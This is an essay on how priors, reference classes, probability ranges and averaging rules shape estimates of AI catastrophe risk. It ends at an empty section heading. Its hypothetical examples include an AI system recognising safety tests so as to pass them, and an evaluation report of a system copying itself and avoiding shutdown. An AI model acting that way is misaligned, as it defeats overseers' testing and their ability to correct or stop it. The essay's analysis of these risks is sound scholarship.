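Ranges also arise when analysts know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives general limits that put the chance of both failing between 0, if they never fail together, and 10%, if they always do. The familiar answer of 1% comes from assuming that the failures are independent.

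An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so without assumptions its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Any narrower range comes from a theory or a comparison with other cases. For asteroid 2024 YR4, it came from the theory of gravitation. That is a strong assumption, but relying on it made the estimate hardly less credible because nobody in the field doubts it. Estimates for an AI catastrophe, however, rely on assumptions that some competent people reject.

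### A range that never narrows

Someone who knows nothing about a question might try to be completely neutral by including every prior, so that their range runs from 0 to 100%. They could then never learn anything about the question, a problem known as inertia.

Suppose evidence favours a low-risk hypothesis about a new technology over a high-risk one by 1,000 to 1. A committee member who gave the high-risk hypothesis 50% now gives it 0.1%, but one who gave it 99.99% still gives it 91%, and one who gave it 99.9999% still gives it 99.9%. For any probability below 100%, some member started high enough to end up there. The committee's range therefore stays the same even though nearly every member has changed their mind, whereas under screening hardly any of them would.

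The next table shows the top of the range after evidence of different strengths against the high-risk hypothesis.

| Highest prior in the set | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| Every prior allowed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The statistician Peter Walley did not see inertia as a problem. He thought that a model of complete ignorance should be of little practical use, and noted that sets just short of complete ignorance can respond well to evidence. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unfinished, is to remove from the set any members that gave the evidence a very low probability before it arrived.

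These replies all leave out some priors, so somebody has to decide which ones, and that decision can greatly change the resulting range. If the highest prior in the set is 99%, evidence of 1,000 to 1 against lowers the top of the range to 9%, but only to 91% if the highest prior is 99.99%.

### Learning that widens a range

Evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Roger White built a puzzle around it in 2010, and this version uses the stranger's bag. A helper looks into the bag and sees whether the next object is toothpaste. On the heads side of a fair coin, the helper writes the true statement, either "toothpaste" or "not toothpaste", and on the tails side the false one. The helper also paints over the coin's original markings so that nobody else can tell which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%.

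The coin lands with "toothpaste" showing. If the next object is toothpaste, that side is heads, and if not, it is tails. The probability of heads therefore now equals the probability of toothpaste, 10% to 80%. If "not toothpaste" had come up, the probability of heads would have been 20% to 90%. In White's version, the observer knows nothing about the statement, so the range for heads becomes 0 to 100% whichever side lands up.

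White finds this absurd for two reasons. First, a message that someone cannot interpret should not affect their view of a fair coin. Second, the reflection principle requires people's present beliefs to match what they expect to believe later, so someone who knows they will have a range of 0 to 100% whatever they see should have that range already.

Defenders reply that anyone who didn't give toothpaste exactly 50% learns something about the coin from the message. Someone who gave toothpaste 80% should now give heads 80%, and White's puzzle doesn't show that this person has made a mistake. People with different precise probabilities for toothpaste would agree about the coin before the toss and disagree afterwards, though each had reasoned correctly.

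They answer the reflection argument by saying that a range only summarises the committee's views. The member who gave toothpaste 10% will give heads either 10% or 90%, depending on which side shows. These outcomes are equally likely, so the member's future probability for heads averages 50%, the same as their present one. The same holds for every other member. In White's version the two possible ranges look identical, but the members hold different positions in each. Hart and Titelbaum add that the puzzle involves learning an "if and only if" statement, and that this produces surprising results even for people with precise probabilities.

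The replies show that dilation is consistent, but it undermines a result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Roughly speaking, he showed that free information has a positive expected value for people with precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele argue that part of this result still holds under dilation. Dilation also means that a wide range of probabilities isn't always a sign of little evidence.

Something similar could happen with safety tests of AI. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that a safe system passes a certain test 90% of the time. They don't know how well a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave, so its chance of passing could be anything from 10% to 100%. If the system passes, the probability that it is dangerous becomes 2.7% to 21.7%. If it fails, the probability becomes 0 to 69% (zero if dangerous systems never fail). Either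 result replaces an agreed number with a range, because nobody knows how often dangerous systems pass. The test could still be useful if researchers found out how well dangerous systems can disguise themselves.

### Turning down a certain five dollars

Elga's objection concerns action. He imagines someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10% to 80%, cares only about money, and knows in advance that she will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

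| Probability of rain | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 | $5 |

Anyone with a single probability will take at least one bet, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But for someone with the full range, each bet is attractive at some probabilities in it and unattractive at others. Many rules for acting on a range would therefore allow this person to refuse A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $5.

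Elga considers several ways out. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would have to be worth exactly $45 to them, which is as arbitrary as the precise probability they wanted to avoid. Refusing A could instead narrow their range to 60% to 80%, which would lead them to accept B. But then people could change how likely they think rain is by choosing a coat. Or they could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects that after they refuse A, B has the same possible payoffs as if A had never been offered, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

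Elga concluded that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and also Sahlin and Weirich, found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele think the rule gives strange advice in other cases, and that a reasonable person may sometimes refuse both bets. *Credal Dilemmas* (Moss 2014) argues that our intuitions about such sequences of choices, once we appreciate how complex they are, support imprecise beliefs rather than count against them. How a government should choose between policies when it has only a range is a separate question.

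Even if Elga's original argument had succeeded, it would not have established which probability to adopt. He explicitly allows that two people with the same evidence might both be rational while assigning different precise probabilities. One could therefore accept his conclusion and still think that the published estimates for AI depend on the framework.

Ranges are also hard to score. A forecaster who always answers "0 to 100%" will never be wrong, and it is difficult to design a score that penalises this without also pushing honest forecasters to report narrower ranges than they believe. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe, as with the logarithmic score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, build on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, and propose a weaker requirement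 that a scoring rule can meet.

### Who chooses the endpoints

A range can include the results of several frameworks, but someone still has to decide which frameworks are reasonable enough to count. In the example based on Blee-Goldman's argument, where high-risk models give a probability of 90% and low-risk models give 1%, the range depends on how strongly a framework can favour either group and still count as reasonable.

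| Strongest preference admitted, in either direction | Range for P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 31% to 60% |
| 5 bits | 3.7% to 87% |
| 10 bits | 1.1% to 90% |

Two analysts who both report ranges can therefore still disagree because they set different limits on which estimates to include. A range may even be more sensitive to this choice than an average. Removing Thorstad from the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report would raise the bottom of the range fiftyfold, from 0.00002% to about 0.001%, but would raise the simple average only from about 17% to 18%.

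If a precise probability is arbitrary, the precise endpoints of a range seem arbitrary too. One could use a set of possible ranges, but someone would have to choose that set. Jon Williamson argues that we should get off this "uncertainty escalator" at the start and use a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be as complicated as its purpose requires, just as someone calculating the tides must include the Moon but can leave out Venus. Lyon (2017) treats imprecise beliefs as vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. He also keeps a best guess alongside the range and presents evidence that this can help when combining several people's estimates.

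In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends the use of probability ranges by people who try to influence the distant future. In one example, someone gives a probability of 45% to 65% that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. DiGiovanni concedes that 42% to 66% might have been just as good, but argues that being unable to avoid every arbitrary choice is no reason to make more of them than necessary.

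This is a reasonable defence of ranges. They still depend on the framework, but readers can see some of that dependence. Readers can learn from a range of 4% to 87%, but not from a single estimate of 45%, that frameworks the author considers reasonable lead to very different answers.

Small pieces of evidence also affect a range differently from a best guess. In DiGiovanni's example, the number of people who have signed an open letter calling for a pause rises from about 34,000 to 40,000. Someone who had thought a pause equally likely to reduce or increase the risk would now lean towards a pause. Someone with a range of 45% to 65% might move each end up slightly and still have no view on whether the pause would help.

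DiGiovanni also rejects the Bayesian weighted average, because the weights are usually as hard to justify as the original number. People may be able to name a best guess if forced to, but that doesn't mean they believe it. Averaging can also lose something the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a one-third chance of failing and another gives each two-thirds, but both think the failures are independent. The average chance for each safeguard is a half, so if the failures are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But the experts' own probabilities that both fail are one-ninth and four-ninths, which average about 28%. A Bayesian can defend the higher figure, because one safeguard failing is evidence that the more pessimistic expert is right about the other.

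DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't conceive of many relevant futures, so those who care equally about everyone affected cannot compare the overall consequences of their strategies. The essay does not make the less ambitious claim that probability ranges for AI must be wide. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critiques of the series that contains the essay, with $7,000 in regular prizes and up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry that solved the problem or refuted the argument decisively enough to move the debate.

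## How much the choice of prior, reference class and averaging rule changes the result

According to all four views, an estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe depends to some extent on the framework used. The views differ on how much it depends on the framework and how much that matters. Switching frameworks can change an estimate for an AI catastrophe by a factor of a thousand or more, but such a large change is worrying only if both frameworks are reasonable.

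### One case, many classes

Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen uses her case to show that even a medical statistic depends on the choice of reference class. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, whereas about one in eight women in general develops the disease. Jolie also belonged to other classes, such as actors and mothers, each with its own frequency of breast cancer.

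Philosophers now call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach described it in the twentieth century and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice works well for Jolie because many women carry the mutation. It doesn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened, because the narrowest class has no cases, and any class with plenty of cases also contains things quite unlike AI.

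Many philosophers saw the reference class problem as an objection only to defining probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects most other accounts, including versions of the Bayesian one. Bayesian accounts that place no limits on what people may believe escape it, but Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should let such a probability guide their actions. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should constrain the belief. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes large numbers of predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case.

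### Species, inventions and faulty cars

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the arrival of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table gives the resulting chances of human extinction within fifty years. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so very small numbers lower it much more than they lower an ordinary average.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest estimate |
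|---|---|---|---|
| New, unusually capable species (share of other species they wipe out) | 6.7% | 0.52% | 67% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.065% | 58.5% |
| Recorded AI incidents, extended to 8 billion deaths | 0.072% | 0.14% | about 0.5% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 0.056% |
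| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.032% | – |

In the row for AI incidents, the geometric mean is the larger of the two averages because Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate before calculating it. A single zero would otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. The original summary gives a fifty-year maximum of 0.104%, which seems to be the ten-year figure repeated by mistake, since the yearly maximum implies about 0.5% over fifty years.

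With the arithmetic mean, the estimate for the class of new species is more than 1,200 times the estimate for other causes of extinction. The estimate also varies greatly with how the class of new species is defined. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans reached them, so the extinction rate is 50% if humans are the only species counted as a newcomer of superior intelligence. Counting all eight species of great ape, or all of the about 450 species of primate, lowers the rate, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them except humans caused extinctions. The next table shows the average for each definition of the class, first for species and then for genera, the larger groups to which species belong.

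| Newcomers included | Share of megafauna species lost | Share of megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| All great apes | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| All primates | 0.11% | 0.93% |

Every figure in the table comes from the same wave of extinctions. Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. Human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, so if AI took as long, almost none would fall within the first fifty. But an AI might do as much computing in fifty years as humanity did in its whole history. Freitas-Groff gave each possibility half the weight, and so halved the figures for humans before including them in the fifty-year average.

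The estimates for biological attacks extend a curve from small attacks to ones that kill everybody. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries the same with the record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law. Asteroid impacts follow the same type of curve, but astronomers can check theirs by counting asteroids. Extended to the whole human population, the curve for attacks gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in fifty years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The exponent, which determines how steeply the curve falls, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period of the record, a difference of 1.5. Even if the shallowest and steepest curves agreed about attacks with 1,000 deaths, they would differ at 8 billion deaths, which is 8 million times as many, by a factor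 of 8 million to the power of 1.5, or about 23 billion.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. For example, a person who is very worried about AI probably has the fate of other animals in mind. The reply is fair, but it implies that the classes cannot settle the number. Freitas-Groff's summary gives probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, as starting points.

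### Counting safe years

An estimator could ignore animals and cars and simply count the years in which no catastrophe has happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. It assumes that the catastrophe has the same chance every year, and that before any evidence arrives every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is the Beta(1, 1) prior from the example of the coin with an unknown bias. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n safe years in a row is 1 / (n + 1), and the chance of n + m safe years is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the probability for n + m years by the one for n years gives the chance that another m safe years will follow. The risk is whatever remains:

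P(catastrophe in the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

The next table applies the rule to the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, with three starting points for the count. The last column uses Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on chances near 0% and 100%. Statisticians often choose it because it gives consistent results whether they measure the chance as a probability, as odds or on some other scale.

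| Start of the count | Safe years so far | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.025% | 0.012% |
| AI research | 70 | 51% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 94% | 77% |

Replacing Laplace's prior with Jeffreys' lowers each estimate by at most a factor of two. Changing where the count starts can alter the result by a factor of up to 3,800, and each starting point has a serious weakness.

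Counting years from the first *Homo sapiens* is useful for estimating the risk of extinction from natural causes, which could have struck in any of the 300,000 years, but much less useful for AI, which existed in almost none of them. Counting from the beginnings of AI research in the 1950s has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because early programs played board games and proved simple theorems, and no failure of theirs could have killed everyone. The rule also assumes a constant yearly risk, although AI systems have become far more capable.

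Starting the count with ChatGPT in late 2022 restricts it to systems more like today's, but four years are too few to outweigh the prior. With no safe years at all, Laplace's rule gives a 74/75, or 98.7%, risk of catastrophe by 2100, even though its prior looks neutral because it treats all yearly probabilities as equally likely. The four safe years lower this only to 94%.

An estimator can also use priors other than Laplace and Jeffreys. Beta(0.01, 1) starts with an average yearly risk of about 1%, which is not especially low, but after 70 safe years it gives a risk of 0.7% by 2100. The difference comes from the first number of the Beta distribution, which acts like a count of catastrophes already seen. For the bridges, it made little difference whether that number was 1 or 0.01, because the record added 128 collapses to it. When the event has never happened, the record adds nothing to that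 number, so the estimate still depends heavily on the value chosen.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a peer-reviewed survey of 67 published claims, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) similarly write that the prior matters disproportionately where evidence is sparse. One source of such priors is the doomsday argument, which reasons from humanity's likely position within its own history. Some versions put the chance of extinction below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years, while others put it at 20% over the next century. Laplace's rule also gives 2.5% over 5,100 years for a species 200,000 years old.

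### Percentage points or factors of ten

Suppose a forecaster is sure only that the risk from AI lies between 0.01% and 50%. A uniform prior weights every percentage point in that range equally, while a log-uniform prior weights every factor of ten equally.

| Prior | Weight on risks below 1% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Log-uniform | 54% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

The estimate is again the mean, and switching from a uniform to a log-uniform prior lowers it by a factor of about four. The medians differ far more. The log-uniform mean also depends heavily on where the range begins. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.01% to one in a billion reduces it to 2.5%, while the uniform mean stays at 25%.

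The choice of scale can matter even when there are direct measurements. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, and climate scientists have long debated which prior to use for it. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the doubling traps an extra 4 watts of heat per square metre, and satellites measure that the Earth loses an extra 1.6 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Warming stops when the extra heat lost equals the extra heat trapped, at 4 / 1.6, or 2.5 degrees.

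The warming can exceed 5 degrees only if the true heat loss is below 0.8 watts, which is two standard deviations under the measured value. From the same measurement, the chance of that is 2.3% with a uniform prior on the heat loss and 12% with a uniform prior on the warming from 0 to 20 degrees. The second figure is higher because that prior puts three-quarters of its probability above 5 degrees. If that prior had no upper limit, the calculation would not produce an answer.

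More precise data would remove this disagreement. If better satellites halved the measurement error, the chance of more than 5 degrees of warming would be below 0.02% with either prior. The choice of prior affects the upper tail because the evidence is limited, and climate scientists can collect more without waiting for extreme warming.

### Three ways to average 25% and 0.1%

In a Forecasting Research Institute study of disagreement about AI, the typical estimate was 25% in the worried group and 0.1% in the sceptical group. One could combine these two figures using any of three common averaging rules.

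| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | half of (25% + 0.1%) | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean | square root of (25% × 0.1%) | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | square root of (1/3 × 1/999), turned back into a probability | 1.8% |

The main result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* depends on this choice. The essay was written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented. In it, 42 people who follow the subject gave probabilities for the steps of Carlsmith's argument, adapted to assume that the AI exists and to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%.

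The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results, calculated from odds, was 1.6%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that people overestimate it because they multiply average answers and ignore the spread.

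A smaller example shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose half the respondents say 90% and half say 10% for each of two steps. The average answer is 50% for each step, which gives 25% for both. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying them gives four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their arithmetic mean is also 25%, but their geometric mean is 9%, or 12.5% if calculated from odds. Including the spread of answers leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged, so the whole reduction comes from the averaging rule.

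The same should hold for the essay's simulations if they drew the steps independently, as the essay describes. The results would then have an arithmetic mean of about 18.7%. A commenter put the arithmetic mean of the published results at 9.65%, which is still six times the headline figure.

The commenter also argued that the geometric mean is the wrong rule for one person's uncertainty about which world they live in. Suppose two kinds of urn are equally common, one with 1 red ball in 100 and the other with 49 in 100. Someone who draws a ball from a random urn will get red 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A person who believed the 9% would refuse a bet that wins $80 on red and loses $20 otherwise, though the bet earns $5 on average.

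The essay's author replied that the survey answers were forecasts by different people, and there are good reasons to combine forecasts by the geometric mean of odds. One is that the result is the same whether people update before or after combining their estimates. Suppose new evidence favours low risk by 10 to 1. If the people who gave 25% and 0.1% update first, their estimates become 3.2% and 0.01%, with an arithmetic mean of 1.62%. If they first average their estimates to 12.6% and then update, they get 1.41%. With the geometric mean of odds, both orders give 0.18%. But this rule can also give a single sceptic great influence. If the sceptic's estimate were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%.

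The simulations also combine answers from different people, even when those people disagree about every step. In the two-step example, suppose half of the respondents answer 90% for both steps and the other half answer 10% for both. The first group's answers imply a total risk of 81% and the second group's imply 1%, so the average total is 41%. Picking answers at random lowers the average to 25% because it also pairs 90% for one step with 10% for the other, a combination no respondent gave. The essay includes the caveat that its method breaks down when answers to different steps are correlated.

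titotal describes a related failure in a real forecast. In 2015, the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives the early stages becomes much more likely to survive the later ones.

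The essay emphasizes the spread of results more than the 1.6%, and recommends that researchers find out whether the world is dangerous or safe. That is useful advice, but the simulated worlds combine the opinions of 42 people, so a risk below 3% in half of those worlds doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the real risk is that low.

### When people answer "1 in X"

The wording of a question can change the answer far more than any of these rules. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance". titotal quotes the median answers, along with those of experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record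 on short-term questions.

| Group | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. titotal thinks the best explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The examples of rare events may have led people to give tiny probabilities, and the percentage format may have led them to give answers above 1%. The follow-up introduced the new format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

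It also doesn't show that the experts' estimates are equally fragile. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, recalled being surprised by the size of the effect but suspected that it was smaller for the experts, who mostly had settled opinions, and for superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving both groups both formats.

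Researchers could test each format on risks with a known probability. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is 700 times too high. If one format repeatedly led people to errors like this, that would be a good reason to distrust it for AI as well.

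### Choices that can be ruled out

A large gap between two estimates may only mean that somebody made a mistake. Beard and colleagues describe two calculations of the risk that experiments on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, yet their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. If either calculation used indefensible inputs, this gap doesn't prove that the risk has no stable estimate.

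Estimators can also test a rule on a risk whose frequency is better known. No asteroid over a kilometre wide has struck in about 5,000 years of recorded history, so Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% chance of such an impact by 2100. Astronomers estimate that these impacts occur roughly once every 600,000 years, which implies a chance of about 0.012%. The rule's estimate is more than a hundred times too high because its prior includes none of what astronomers know. Estimators can also check what a prior implies before they add any evidence. Few people would knowingly begin with a 98.7% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or with a 75% chance of more than 5 degrees of warming.

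These checks rule out the highest results of the year-counting method. The lowest results can be ruled out too, because they rely on 300,000 years without AI, which are not evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff considers product defects and past AI incidents the least informative reference classes, and none of the curves fitted to the AI incidents passed a statistical test. Using the geometric mean to average over one person's uncertainty violates the laws of probability, but those laws don't rule it out for combining several people's forecasts.

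The comparisons with new species and past inventions are harder to dismiss. Limiting the class of species to humans selects the one species known to have caused mass extinction. A class of all primates, however, treats the arrival of a new monkey as comparable to the arrival of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People who think a species needs human-level intelligence to have that kind of power will choose the class of humans, and those who doubt it will choose a larger class.

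For past inventions, the estimate still depends mainly on the prior. One of Freitas-Groff's calculations uses Jeffreys' prior and what works out as nine categories of threatening invention, none of which caused extinction. This gives the next category a 0.5 / 10, or 5%, chance of causing extinction. Freitas-Groff regards such figures as upper limits, because the prior starts at a 50% chance. Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts at 1% and gives 0.01 / 10, or 0.1%, after the same nine categories. The record of no extinctions was about five times as probable under the lower prior, which is some evidence for that prior but not enough to exclude the other. Someone who initially gave the two priors equal weight would now put the risk at about 0.9%.

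If two people each kept their own prior, one's estimate would stay fifty times the other's however many more categories of invention proved harmless, because each harmless category divides both estimates by the same number. The estimates would become close only after an extinction. If the tenth category caused one, the formulas would give 13.6% and 9.2% for the next category.

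## Whether shared evidence brings disagreeing estimators together

The pessimist and the optimist who studied bridges started with estimates a thousandfold apart and nearly agreed after 600,000 bridge-years. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about this kind of convergence. Suppose two people update by Bayes' rule on the same growing record, and neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. Both must then give a probability of 1 that their predictions about the rest of the record will eventually become nearly identical.

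The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one person is certain a coin is fair and another is certain it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible. But the first is sure the share of heads will settle at 50% in the long run, and the second is sure it will settle at 60%, so each rules out the long-run share the other expects. They will go on predicting 50% and 60% however many tosses they watch.

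The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Suppose two people give a catastrophe in 2100 probabilities of 1% and 40%, and both think that nothing observed before then bears on it. They meet the theorem's condition, so they will come to agree, but not until the end of 2100, when they can see whether it happened.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes another theorem, by Robert Aumann, under which rational Bayesians must have the same estimate if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's estimates. This holds even without new evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The article notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. That assumption plainly fails for people whose frameworks differ, so the theorem doesn't show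 that one of them must be irrational.

### Knowing the results but not what they mean

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement about future observations. People who argue about AI also disagree about whether the systems are dangerous, which they can't observe directly. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even very slight uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave two people with very different beliefs after they have seen infinitely many of the same signals.

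In a made-up example, two analysts each give a 50% chance that a certain type of AI is dangerous. They then read the results of a long series of safety tests, each of which either raises a warning or doesn't. The first analyst is 99% sure that the tests work as designed, in which case dangerous systems trigger warnings 69% to 71% of the time and safe ones 29% to 31%. The second is equally sure of this but expects 74% to 76% for dangerous systems and 24% to 26% for safe ones. Both assign the remaining 1% to the possibility that the tests work in some unknown way, in which case any warning rate is equally likely whether the systems are dangerous or not.

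The warning rate settles at 70%. The first analyst expected almost exactly this rate from dangerous systems, so the likelihood ratio approaches about 5,000 to 1, and that analyst is now 99.98% sure of danger. The second analyst expected nothing close to 70%, concludes that the tests don't work as designed, and stays at 50%. More tests would not help, because they would only confirm the 70%. The analysts now make the same predictions about future tests, as Blackwell and Dubins said they would, but they still disagree about the danger.

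Before the first test, each analyst was 99% sure that the results would settle the question. They disagreed because their expectations of how the tests would behave differed by five percentage points. Such uncertainty doesn't always have this large an effect, but the example shows why a long record is not enough if people lack a well-tested account of what produced it.

Shared evidence can also push people further apart. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2021 that this can happen even to perfectly rational people, and that an endless stream of shared evidence may not prevent it. With endless evidence, it can happen only if Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails. With limited evidence, it can happen even if the condition holds, as long as people disagree about what the evidence implies.

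### One event read in opposite directions

Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Independent evaluators then report that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. The first person thinks such a report is more likely in a dangerous world, because it shows dangerous abilities have arrived early. The second thinks it is more likely in a safe world, because it shows evaluators can find these abilities in time for people to respond.

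| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the report if catastrophe is coming | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of the report if it isn't | 30% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | ½ |
| Estimate before the report | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after the report | 33% | 11% |
| Estimate if no such report appears | 12.5% | 30% |

Both people started with odds of 1 to 4. The report doubles the first person's odds to 1 to 2 and halves the second's to 1 to 8, and both updates are consistent with Bayes' rule. The two will disagree afterwards whichever way things turn out. They might narrow the gap by treating the report as two pieces of evidence, one about what AI can do and one about how well people can detect it.

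Real forecasters also read evidence this way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics forecast how particular events would change their estimates. One question concerned a report much like the one above. A worried participant would have raised their estimate by ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Another would have been a little less worried, because evaluators who could reveal such behaviour by 2030 must be doing their work well.

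The participants split even more evenly over how the risk of an existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said the risk would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Both camps were divided on the question, so loyalty to one side can't explain the disagreement.

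People may also be unsure of their own interpretation of the evidence. The researchers asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When participants had about ten minutes for the question, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the events didn't happen. The wording may also have differed between the two versions, but the group treated the events as evidence for catastrophe in one and against it in the other, so these answers don't reliably predict how anyone will react.

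Public debate shows a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, using several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found that the speakers disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

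A weakness of the method is that the models had to infer premises the speakers never stated. Three-quarters of the conclusions in the full set of interviews depended on at least one such premise. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the results for thirty speakers. If their finding holds, the two sides already accept most of the same facts about today's AI and draw different conclusions from them, so giving both sides more of these facts won't do much to bring them together.

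### The tournament of 2022

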